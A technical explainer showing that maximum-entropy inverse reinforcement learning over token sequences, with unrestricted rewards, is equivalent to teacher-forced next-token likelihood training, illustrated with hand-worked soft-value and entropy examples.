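# Why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on text reduces to maximum-likelihood training

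## Inverse reinforcement learning and text generation as a decision process

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. IRL suits tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to score, such as walking or driving. Its most popular form, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that the demonstrator favours actions with higher rewards but does not always take the best one.

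Large language models also learn from demonstrations. Pretraining and most fine-tuning raise the probability that a model gives to existing text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, without computing a reward. Yet when maximum-entropy IRL is applied to text with no restriction on the reward function, its search for a reward becomes this same next-token training. The derivation is short, but it uses definitions from two fields, and the dispute over what it means depends largely on their details.

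### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is usually set in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each action in each state. Sometimes it also includes a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In IRL, the reward is unknown. The analyst has demonstrated trajectories of states and actions, and looks for a reward under which they are optimal or close to it.

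In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then receives the same total reward and is therefore optimal. More demonstrations do not help, since even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note, crediting Russell (1998). To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell favoured those that separate the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. They also added a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

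Some of the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless. Doubling a reward does not change which policy earns the most, and neither does potential shaping, which adds the difference between some function of the next state and the same function of the current state. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more troublesome ambiguity, in which two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well but favour different actions in states the demonstrator never visited.

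### How entropy came in

An earlier method, by Abbeel and Ng (2004), does not require the exact reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for a driver might be miles of motorway and number of left turns. If the demonstrator averages six motorway miles and two left turns per trip, the expected reward is 6θ₁ + 2θ₂, and an imitator with the same averages has the same expected reward, whatever the weights. Matching the feature averages thus guarantees equal performance, but it does not determine a unique policy, because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, share the same averages.

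Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, broke the tie with the principle of maximum entropy: among all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, take the one with the highest entropy, since it expresses no preference beyond them. For whole trajectories in a deterministic world the principle gives

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.718. To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximised the probability of the observed trajectories; at the maximum, the feature averages match. So likelihood belonged to the method from the start, but it was the likelihood of whole trajectories, with one normalising sum over all of them.

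Their test used GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, with the road network's more than 300,000 segments as states. On withheld trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched the driver's for 78.79% of the distance, against 77.30% for a rival that scored each turn by the value of the best route after it. The gap was wider in average log-probability, −6.85 against −7.91, so a typical observed route was nearly three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model.

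Random transitions were a weak point. For those the 2008 paper multiplied in the transition probabilities and assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced this approximation. Their objection concerned what the agent can know. A driver who is choosing a turn does not yet know whether the bridge ahead will be blocked, so a model of the turn must not condition on the state of the bridge. They maximised the causal entropy instead, which is the summed entropy of the action choices, each conditioned only on the states seen so far and the earlier actions:

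H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁)

They kept the feature-matching constraint and proved that, among models of the actions, the maximum-causal-entropy model has the smallest worst-case log loss when predicting any behaviour that meets the constraint. For text, the choice between the two entropies makes no difference, because the current state and action determine the next state, which therefore adds no entropy.

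### Soft values and a choice worked by hand

The 2010 solution is a policy that one can compute backwards from the end of an episode. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, describe the same kind of policy from the side of ordinary reinforcement learning. They add to the reward at every state a bonus proportional to the entropy of the policy there. The soft-optimal policy is the one that maximises expected reward plus this bonus. With the bonus at full weight (temperature 1) and no discounting, it satisfies

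Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The soft Q-function Q is the immediate reward plus the expected soft value of the next state s′. The soft value V is a smoothed maximum of Q over the actions, and it is zero once the episode ends. Subtracting V in the last line makes the probabilities sum to one.

When an episode consists of one choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, Q equals the reward. The soft value V is log(e + 1) = log 3.718 = 1.313, so the better action has probability exp(1 − 1.313) = 0.731 and the worse one exp(0 − 1.313) = 0.269. The objective is expected reward plus entropy, which for this policy is 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313, equal to V. Other policies give lower totals. Always taking the better action gives 1 + 0 = 1, and choosing each action with equal probability gives 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193.

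Adding 5 to both rewards raises V by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the original rewards to 2 and 0 would not change an ordinary optimal policy, but here it raises the probability of the better action to 0.881, because the rewards become larger relative to the entropy bonus. Lowering the temperature has the same effect on the probabilities as scaling up the rewards, and as the temperature approaches zero, the smoothed maximum approaches the ordinary maximum.

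With more than one step, the soft value also depends on how many good continuations a state has. The 2008 paper gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One first turn leads to a single route, and the other leads to two. A model that values each turn only by its best continuation rates both turns equally, so the routes get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. With soft values, the turn that leads to two routes is worth log 2 more, so the driver takes it two times in three and each route has probability one third. Trajectory-level maximum-entropy IRL gives the same probabilities.

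Adding entropy to the objective also means that not every policy is optimal under a zero reward. In a deterministic process with a fixed start, a reward of zero everywhere has exactly one soft-optimal policy, the one that makes every complete trajectory equally probable. Different rewards can still lead to the same policy, for example through potential shaping, and Cao and colleagues characterise all the rewards that lead to a given policy under this objective.

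Feature matching requires a reward that is linear in its features, unlike one computed by a neural network. Gleave and Toyer show that for linear rewards, matching features and maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under the soft-optimal policy update the weights in the same direction. The likelihood version extends to non-linear rewards, so anyone who applies IRL to a language model is relying on it. The original maximum-entropy justification no longer holds for non-linear rewards, although Gleave and Toyer report that the method still appears to work well in practice.

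### The token decision process

Text generation fits the scheme with little adjustment. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard formulation. The starting state is the prompt x, and an action is a token from the vocabulary. The next state is the old state with the chosen token appended, a rule called concatenation dynamics here. The response y ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, after which no reward follows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates these transitions with the prompt "The color of the sky". Choosing "is" leads with certainty to "The color of the sky is", and choosing "blue" then completes the sentence.

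Their definition, like that of *Hista and Numca* (2026), a recent paper on value estimation for language models, adds a maximum length. Without this limit, the soft value of a prompt is the logarithm of a sum over infinitely many strings, and that sum can diverge, as it does under a reward of zero. With the limit, every soft value is finite as long as the rewards are. The discount factor in *Hista and Numca* is 1. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is then worth as much as a correct answer of 300, whereas a smaller factor would favour brevity.

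An alternative formulation treats the whole response as one action. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stable reinforcement learning for language models, presents both formulations. In the response-level version, the state is just the prompt, the episode lasts one step and no transition rule is necessary. This version uses the sequence reward R(x, y), which is the sum of the token-level version's reward r over the response. In practice, the two versions differ in the size of their normalising sums. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a response-level policy would need a sum over about 10⁹⁴ strings for twenty-token responses alone, which is far too many to compute, while a token-level policy needs a sum over only 50,000 entries at each step.

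### Deterministic, known, and with a full record

Papers on language models often state together that the transitions are deterministic, that they are known, and that the state contains all the text so far. These are separate properties, and a problem can have some without the others. The Pittsburgh road network is deterministic and the analyst has its map, but the state records only the taxi's current location, which many routes can reach. A robot arm may respond identically to identical commands even though its operator has no equations for it. In a conversation where a person replies between the model's turns, the state can contain the full transcript, but the next state is uncertain because it depends on what the person writes.

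The derivation uses each of these properties. Because transitions are deterministic, the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, with no factor for the environment. Since the transition rule is known, we can construct the next state by appending a token and evaluate its soft value without interacting with an external environment. Each state contains the full record of earlier tokens, so it has exactly one path back to the prompt. The states therefore form a tree, and the reward for a token can depend on everything before it. On the road network, by contrast, the reward for a segment cannot depend on how the driver got there.

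The record also makes the process Markovian. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which the latest token is "brown". That word alone would be a poor state because it does not contain enough of the history to determine what should follow.

### Next-token training, and the claim

A language model in this setting is a policy: given the state, it returns a probability for each token. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a response is

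log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Training maximises this sum over the observed text. Each term conditions on the true preceding tokens, even where the model would have written something else, so the sum is called the teacher-forced likelihood. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the term "teacher forcing" to Williams and Zipser (1989). The sum equals the log-probability of the whole response exactly. If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with pseudolikelihood, which predicts each token from all the others, including later ones, and whose sum is not a likelihood.

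Roboticists have long used the same objective under the name of behaviour cloning. Its main weakness is that the learner trains only on the demonstrator's states. Once it acts alone, a small error takes it to an unfamiliar state, where further errors are more likely. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite the same problem in language models as a reason to look at IRL, which can account for each token's effect on later tokens during training.

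Suppose the reward in the token decision process can be any function of the text so far and the next token. The claim is that finding the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the observed responses most probable is then the same problem as finding the next-token probabilities with the highest teacher-forced likelihood.

Some researchers see results of this kind as an insight into training. The "key insight" of *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is to cast language-model alignment as forward and inverse reinforcement learning. Wulfmeier and colleagues derive an IRL objective that adds a penalty to the usual likelihood, and setting the penalty's weight to zero gives ordinary next-token training. If ordinary training is one setting among several, another might work better, and the reward it implies might be worth extracting.

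The claim can also be read as trivial. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is "always" the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is as true of an untrained network with random weights as of a trained one, since each is soft-optimal for the reward given by its own log-probabilities. The result therefore cannot by itself explain what a network learns from training on human text.

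## Why trajectory entropy and causal entropy agree when the next state is certain

The trajectory-level model normalises over whole responses, while the soft-optimal policy normalises at each token. Next-token training can amount to maximum-entropy IRL only if the two describe the same distribution over responses, which they do in the token decision process. This can be proved by comparing the quantities that the 2008 and 2010 methods maximise, or by multiplying the soft-optimal policy's probabilities along a response, which gives the 2008 formula.

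### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a trajectory is the average of minus the logarithm of its probability. That probability is a product, with one factor for each action the policy takes and one for each state the environment returns. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the entropy splits into two parts. Without discounting, Gleave and Toyer write the split as

H(S, A) = Σₜ H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) + H(A‖S)

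The left-hand side is the trajectory entropy, which the 2008 method maximises. The sum on the right is the transition entropy, the uncertainty about each state given the previous state and action. The last term is the causal entropy, which the 2010 method maximises.

When transitions are deterministic, each state that follows an action has probability 1, so its log-probability is zero. The only part of the transition entropy that can be nonzero is the entropy of the prompt, which no policy can change. A policy that maximises the trajectory entropy therefore also maximises the causal entropy. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that the 2010 and 2008 models as a whole are identical if every transition probability is 0 or 1.

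When transitions are random, the first term depends on what the agent does, because some actions have noisier outcomes than others. An action that triggers a fair coin flip adds log 2 = 0.693 to the trajectory entropy, the same amount as choosing between two actions with equal probability, even though the agent doesn't choose how the coin lands. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and warns that it can produce policies that simply head for the noisiest parts of the environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that compares IRL with economists' models of choice, calls the effect a risk-seeking bias.

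Causal entropy also differs from the ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given all the states, even for text. Each state after the first contains the tokens chosen so far, so the full sequence of states determines every action. The ordinary conditional entropy is therefore zero for every policy, which makes it useless as an objective. Causal entropy avoids this problem because it conditions each token only on the text before it.

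### The soft values cancel

The second derivation starts from the soft-optimal policy, which picks actions with probability exp(Q − V). In the token decision process the next state is certain, so Q is the token's reward plus the soft value of that one state, with no expectation to take. Writing s₁ for the prompt x and sₜ₊₁ for the text after token t, the log-probability of a token is

log π(yₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

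For a response of three tokens, the terms to add are

r₁ + V(s₂) − V(x)

r₂ + V(s₃) − V(s₂)

r₃ + 0 − V(s₃)

The zero in the last line is the soft value of the finished response. V(s₂) and V(s₃) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Sums of this kind are called telescoping. What remains is the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt, and taking the exponential gives

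π(y | x) = exp(R(x, y)) / exp(V(x))

This is the 2008 formula with Z = exp(V(x)). Gleave and Toyer prove it for any deterministic process with a fixed starting state. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which extracts token-level rewards from demonstrations, uses the same kind of cancellation on the tree of token sequences.

The two calculations give the same probability in a small example. Suppose the possible answers to a prompt are "no", "yes" and "yes please". The tokens "yes" and "please" each have reward 1, while "no" and the end-of-sequence token have reward 0. After "yes", the model can stop or add "please", so the soft value there is log(1 + e) = 1.313. The Q-value is then 1 + 1.313 = 2.313 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which gives the prompt a soft value of log(e^2.313 + 1) = 2.408. The policy therefore generates "yes" with probability 0.910 and then "please" with probability 0.731, so the probability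 of "yes please" is 0.665. The trajectory-level model weights the three answers by e⁰, e¹ and e², or 1, 2.718 and 7.389. These weights add up to 11.107, so the probability of "yes please" is again 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665.

The entropies agree too. The distribution over the three complete answers has an entropy of 0.83. The first token choice contributes 0.30 and the second contributes 0.53, after weighting by the probability of reaching it, so the token-by-token total is also 0.83.

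The terms cancel only because the soft value that one token's Q adds for the next state equals the amount that the next token subtracts to normalise its probabilities. A policy that looked ahead with an ordinary maximum but still normalised with the log-sum-exp would give "yes" a Q of only 2, and "yes please" would end up with a probability of 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.644. Sequences lose some probability at every state with several good continuations, which is also why the three equally good routes in the previous section came out at 50%, 25% and 25%. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds this defect in Bayesian IRL, a method from 2007, and calls it label bias.

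Discounting also breaks the cancellation. With a discount factor γ below 1, the first token adds γV(s₂) but the second subtracts V(s₂). Gleave and Toyer restore the cancellation by raising later action probabilities to smaller and smaller powers, but the resulting products no longer form a normalised probability distribution. For text with γ = 1, the formula gives the actual probability of the response.

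### One normaliser per prompt

The normaliser exp(V(x)) depends on the prompt x. Gleave and Toyer's proof has a single starting state, so it needs only one normaliser, but a model that answers many prompts has a different one for each. If prompts arrive at random, the probability of a prompt and response together is the probability of the prompt times exp(R(x, y) − V(x)).

Using one normaliser for all prompts would give a different model. Suppose the dataset has a second prompt with only one possible answer, which has reward 0. The second prompt's total weight is 1, and the first prompt's is 11.107. A shared normaliser would give the first prompt 92% of the probability, however rarely users send it. The reward would then have to account for how often each prompt occurs as well as which answer is chosen. The trajectory-level model therefore matches a language model only when both condition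 on the prompt. When a model trains on whole documents, each document can start from the same empty prompt, so one normaliser is enough.

### A gamble that separates the two models

A single choice shows how the models differ when outcomes are random. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives +2 or −4 with equal probability, so its average reward is −1. The soft-optimal policy uses this average, so Q is 0 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one, and the agent chooses the risky action with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.269.

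The trajectory-level model, with the transition probabilities multiplied in as in the 2008 paper, gives the safe trajectory a weight of 1, the lucky gamble ½e² = 3.695, and the unlucky gamble ½e⁻⁴ = 0.009. After normalisation, the risky action has probability 0.787, and 99.8% of that falls on the lucky trajectory, which therefore has probability 0.785. No policy can produce this distribution, because the coin is fair and even an agent who always gambles wins only half the time. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) makes the general point that, under random transitions, the maximum-entropy distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the environment's dynamics.

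The models differ in how they average over the next state. The causal model adds the expected soft value E[V(s′)] to the reward, whereas for the trajectory-level model

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

The exponential gives good outcomes much more weight than bad ones, so this formula gives the gamble a value of 1.309 instead of −1. If the next state is certain, there is nothing to average, so the logarithm undoes the exponential and both models give the action the value r(s, a) + V(s′). If the risky action always yielded −1, both models would give it probability 0.269.

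The entropy bonus from the coin flip explains only part of the gap. Suppose an agent must follow a real policy but receives the full trajectory entropy as its bonus. The coin flip adds 0.693 to the value of the gamble, raising it to −0.307, so the agent gambles with probability 0.424. The rest of the increase, from 0.424 to 0.787, comes from the trajectory-level model's ability to change the odds of the coin.

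Economists derive the soft-optimal policy in another way, which helps explain the difference. In the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* surveys, a person always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a random shock that only that person sees. When the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, an outside observer sees choices with exactly the soft-optimal probabilities. The person learns the shocks before choosing but the result of the coin only afterwards, so they can pick the best action but not the best outcome. The trajectory-level model gives the probabilities that would result if the person could pick an action and its outcome together, with the log of the outcome's probability added to the value of each pair.

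Gleave and Toyer use this "log cost" to explain an example with higher stakes. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route of two steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. The trajectory-level model treats the lucky outcome as available for a penalty of log 2, or 0.693. With a small enough discount factor, it makes the shortcut more likely than the safe route because the shortcut can reach the goal sooner, although the safe route always has the higher expected return. Even without discounting or other rewards, it gives the shortcut a probability of one third. The shortcut's expected reward is then −49.5, so the soft-optimal policy takes it with a probability of about 10⁻²².

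In IRL, the mistake distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an analyst sees many people take the first gamble 26.9% of the time, knows its payoffs, and wants to infer the value of the safe action. The causal model correctly infers 0. The trajectory-level model predicts far more gambling at that value, so it can fit the data only if the safe action is worth 2.31.

### Staying close to the natural dynamics

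Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the trajectory-level model a firmer basis for random environments, where they consider the original derivation heuristic. They start from q(τ), the product of the starting-state and transition probabilities along a trajectory, with no factor for the actions. Among all distributions p that match the demonstrator's average features, they look for the one closest to q. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) under p. The solution is

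p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z

which is the 2008 model with its transition probabilities. On this reading, the model stays as close to the environment's natural dynamics as the matched features allow, but it does not have to obey them. In the gamble, it turns a fair coin into one that comes up lucky 99.8% of the time, because the lucky outcome pays six units more than the unlucky one.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximate its gradients when transitions are random. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards better in their experiments. This makes the model more practical in random environments, but it can still fit a distribution that no agent could produce.

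The same divergence leads to causal entropy if we also require p to come from an actual policy, so that p is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the true transition probabilities. The transition probabilities then cancel in p/q, and the divergence equals minus the causal entropy. Minimising the divergence therefore maximises causal entropy, as the 2010 method does. Both methods minimise the same divergence, but only the 2010 method requires that a policy could produce the result.

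For text, this requirement excludes no distribution over the responses to a prompt, because the state contains all the earlier tokens and a policy can produce any such distribution by setting the token probabilities. Each response has q = 1 given the prompt, so the divergence is the negative of the ordinary entropy of the responses. Both methods therefore maximise that entropy over the same set of distributions.

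### What a known transition rule adds

The trajectory formula still holds when a process is deterministic but the analyst does not know its transition rule, as with the robot arm in the previous section. However, the analyst cannot then list the possible trajectories or compute the soft values backwards from the end. Gleave and Toyer describe methods for this situation, including guided cost learning, which estimates the normaliser from sampled trajectories and has to keep retraining the sampling policy as the reward changes. With text, there is no dynamics model to estimate.

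Economists usually face a harder problem, because the full likelihood in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* multiplies choice probabilities by transition probabilities, and both can contain unknown parameters. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a policy has 30 free numbers, while the transition table has 400 entries. Economists also need to know what people believe about the transitions, since choices depend on what people expect to happen. They commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption is trivial for someone adding a word to a sentence, because the next state is certain.

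When the transitions are certain, the telescoping is also exact for every single text. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive an identity that shows what would otherwise be left over. At temperature 1 and with a fixed starting state, it is

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = V(s₁) − R(τ) + Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)])

The expectation is over the possible next states, given the current state and action. Each term in the last sum measures how much better the actual next state was than the average one. If the model writes every token, with no user turns or tool output in between, all these terms are zero, and the negative log-likelihood of a response is exactly V(x) − R(x, y).

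With random transitions, the leftover terms average zero but can be large in any one trajectory. The starting state of the gamble has soft value log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. If the payoff comes after the coin lands, the leftover term is +3 for a win and −3 for a loss. Without this term, the formula would give a winning gamble a "probability" of exp(2 − 0.313) = 5.4. With equally many wins and losses in a dataset, the errors cancel, but with 520 wins in 1,000 gambles they average 0.12 per gamble. Gleave and Toyer drop the leftover terms when they connect feature matching to maximum likelihood. They note that this is not exact for a finite sample but consider it a reasonable approximation given enough demonstrations.

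V(s₁) − R(τ) is the loss in min-max IRL, the formulation behind the 2010 method. It measures how far a demonstration falls short of the highest expected reward plus entropy that any policy can achieve. For a given set of candidate rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood when both are averaged over the demonstrator's true distribution. They prove the same equivalence on a finite dataset when the dynamics are deterministic. If the prompts are random, the two losses still coincide as long as the IRL loss averages V(x) over the prompts in the dataset rather than over all the prompts that might have occurred.

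The equivalence also affects how hard it is to find a reward. In a deterministic process, V(x) − R(x, y) is a convex function of the reward, so any local minimum is also a global one. Random transitions can make the negative log-likelihood non-convex, although the min-max loss stays convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a two-step problem and a single demonstration. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 under one reward and 1.48 under another, but 1.64 under the reward halfway between them, so a search that only moves downhill could not go straight from the second reward to the first. For text, the loss is convex in the rewards themselves, but if a neural network computes the reward, the loss need not be convex in the network's weights.

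V(x) is hard to compute even when the transition rule is known. For an arbitrary reward, it is the logarithm of a sum over every possible response, and its gradient is an average over responses sampled from the soft-optimal policy. A method that adjusts a reward directly would have to recompute or estimate that average after every update.

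## From fitting a reward to next-token likelihood

Next-token training lowers the loss V(x) − R(x, y) without summing over every possible response, because a change of variables replaces the reward with scores that a language model already computes.

### Solving the inner problem

Researchers often write maximum-entropy IRL as a max-min problem over a reward and a policy. Gleave and Toyer derive it from the 2010 method by converting the feature-matching constraint into a penalty with one multiplier per feature. The multipliers turn out to be the weights of a reward. For text, where R can be any function of the prompt and response, the problem for one prompt is to choose R to maximise

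mean R(x, y) − max over π of ( E[R(x, y′)] + H(π) )

The mean is over the demonstrated responses y. The expectation is over responses y′ sampled from the policy π, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. This is the min-max loss from the previous section with its sign reversed.

For a fixed R, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Let p_R be the soft-optimal distribution over responses, exp(R(x, y) − V(x)). R then equals log p_R + V(x), and substituting this into the bracket gives

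E[R(x, y′)] + H(π) = V(x) − KL(π ‖ p_R)

The divergence is zero when π is p_R and positive otherwise, so the maximum is V(x). The objective is therefore the mean of R(x, y) − V(x), which is the mean log-probability of the demonstrated responses. Solving the max-min problem is the same as choosing the reward with the highest likelihood.

The identity also gives the error when a method solves the inner problem only approximately. Any policy other than p_R attains less than V(x), so the objective overstates the log-likelihood by exactly that policy's divergence from p_R. Adversarial methods can have this error because they train a policy alongside the reward. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compares this policy to the generator of a generative adversarial network and the reward to its discriminator. The algorithm that Gleave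 and Toyer present avoids the error by computing the soft-optimal policy exactly before each gradient step on the reward weights.

### Replacing the reward with logits

*IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for learning from demonstrations, removes the nested loop by searching over soft Q-functions instead of rewards. In the token decision process, Q is the token's reward plus the soft value of the next state, so rearranging gives

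r(sₜ, yₜ) = Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)

This formula is the inverse soft Bellman map, and it works for any Q. If we assign an arbitrary number Q(s, a) to each token a in each state s and compute V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), the formula returns a reward whose soft Q-function is Q. *IQ-Learn* proves that, for a fixed policy, there is a one-to-one correspondence between Q-functions and rewards, so a search over Q-functions misses no reward.

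For a response of three tokens, substituting for each reward in R(x, y) − V(x) gives

[Q₁ − V(s₂)] + [Q₂ − V(s₃)] + [Q₃ − 0] − V(x)

Each soft value can now move into the bracket of the token chosen in that state:

[Q₁ − V(x)] + [Q₂ − V(s₂)] + [Q₃ − V(s₃)]

Every bracket is the log-probability of one observed token given the text before it, so the sum is the teacher-forced likelihood.

The same cancellations produced the trajectory formula, but this calculation starts from Q instead of r. V(s) therefore depends only on the Q-values at s, whereas computing it from r requires the rewards of everything that could follow s. For each prefix, a language model's last layer outputs one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. If we treat the logits as Q, V(s) is the logarithm of that sum, which the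 model already computes at every training step.

A soft Q-function must still be consistent with the soft values of later states, but when the reward can be anything, every set of logits is consistent with some reward. The consistency condition only determines which reward that is, and training never needs to compute that reward. If we allowed only certain rewards, we would have to use the later states to check whether the reward implied by the logits was one of them.

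### Four strings worked by hand

Suppose a dataset contains only the two-letter strings aa, ab, ba and bb, with frequencies 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The length is fixed, so there is no end-of-sequence token. One reward that fits the data is 0 for the first letter and, for the second, log 5 in aa, 0 in ab, and log 2 in both ba and bb. The exponentials of these rewards are 5, 1, 2 and 2, which are proportional to the frequencies.

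We compute the soft values backwards from the end. After "a", the two possible rewards give V(a) = log(5 + 1) = log 6. After "b", they give V(b) = log(2 + 2) = log 4. The first letter has no reward, so its Q-value is the soft value of the state it leads to, and V(start) = log(6 + 4) = log 10. The policy chooses "a" first with probability 6/10 and "b" first with probability 4/10. After "a", it chooses "a" again with probability 5/6, and after "b", it chooses each letter with probability 1/2.

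| Letter | Reward paid at the end | Soft Q | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0 | log 6 = 1.792 | 0.6 | −0.511 |
| b, first | 0 | log 4 = 1.386 | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| a, after a | log 5 = 1.609 | 1.609 | 5/6 | −0.182 |
| b, after a | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | −1.792 |
| a, after b | log 2 = 0.693 | 0.693 | 1/2 | −0.693 |
| b, after b | log 2 = 0.693 | 0.693 | 1/2 | −0.693 |

Counting strings in the data gives the same probabilities without using rewards: 60% of the strings start with "a", and five sixths of those continue with "a". The two objectives also have the same value. The mean reward of the data minus V(start) is 1.082 − 2.303 = −1.221. The mean log-likelihood is also −1.221, with −0.673 from the first letter and −0.548 from the second. No other reward can give a higher value, because −1.221 is minus the entropy of the data.

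The last column of the table, log π, can serve as a reward. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. Each letter's Q-value therefore equals its reward, and the policy chooses it with probability exp(log π) = π, as before. The total reward for aa falls from 1.609 to log 0.5 = −0.693, and the totals for the other three strings fall by the same amount, log 10. Each letter's new reward equals its old reward plus V(next state) − V(current state), where V is the soft value under the old reward. This is potential shaping. For example, the reward for the first "a" changes from 0 to log 6 − log 10 = −0.511.

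There are infinitely many other choices. Adding 1 to both logits after "a" does not change the policy, but it raises V(a) by 1. The inverse map lowers the reward for the first "a" by 1 and raises both rewards after it by 1, so the totals for aa and ab stay the same. The data therefore determine each response's total reward up to one constant per prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens, since each prefix after the prompt adds one free number.

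### A theorem about two kinds of model

Blondel and colleagues prove the general result as a correspondence between two families of models. A globally normalised model, also called an energy-based model, scores whole responses with R and normalises with one sum over all of them. This is the trajectory-level model from IRL. A locally normalised model, such as an autoregressive language model, normalises at each token.

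Their first result says that the following rule pairs every token reward r with exactly one set of logits q:

q(s, y) = r(s, y), if y is the end-of-sequence token

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y), for any other token

The globally normalised model with reward r then gives each response the same probability as the locally normalised model with logits q does, and the logarithm of the global sum equals V(x).

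They derive this rule from the chain rule of probability, without assuming an agent that maximises anything. The four strings have weights 5, 1, 2 and 2. The probability of starting with "a" is the weight of the strings that start with "a" divided by the total weight, or (5 + 1)/10. The probability of a second "a" after the first is 5/6. The soft value of a prefix is the logarithm of the total weight of all the responses that begin with it. The soft Bellman equation is this addition done one token at a time, starting from the end.

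When a decision process can revisit states and run forever, the usual proof that a soft Q-function exists and is unique requires a discount factor below 1. Text doesn't need this condition because no prefix recurs and the length is limited, so one backward sweep computes the unique soft Q-function.

The sweep computes logits from rewards recursively, because the logits for a prefix depend on the logits of every longer prefix, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with length. If we already have the logits, we can compute the rewards at all positions of a response in parallel, and the number of terms is proportional to vocabulary size times length. For twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about a million terms.

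The second result is that, for any distribution of prompts and responses, the lowest achievable average loss is the same whether one searches over logits, token rewards or sequence rewards. Logits reach that minimum exactly when the token reward paired with them does. For logits and token rewards, this follows from the pairing, because both searches cover the same set of distributions, parameterized differently. Sequence rewards add no further distributions, since a token reward can always assign a sequence's whole reward to its end-of-sequence token.

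The theorem applies in "function space", where the search covers every possible function, as if each model were a table with a separate entry for every prefix and token. Blondel and colleagues checked it with synthetic models small enough for them to compute the global sum exactly. The reward came from a transformer that could read the whole response, while the language model's transformer could read only earlier tokens. Both reached the same minimum loss. The researchers were more surprised that the loss curves also stayed close throughout training, since the theorem doesn't cover how training reaches the minimum. They also bound the error in the distribution over responses when a network only approximates the required logits.

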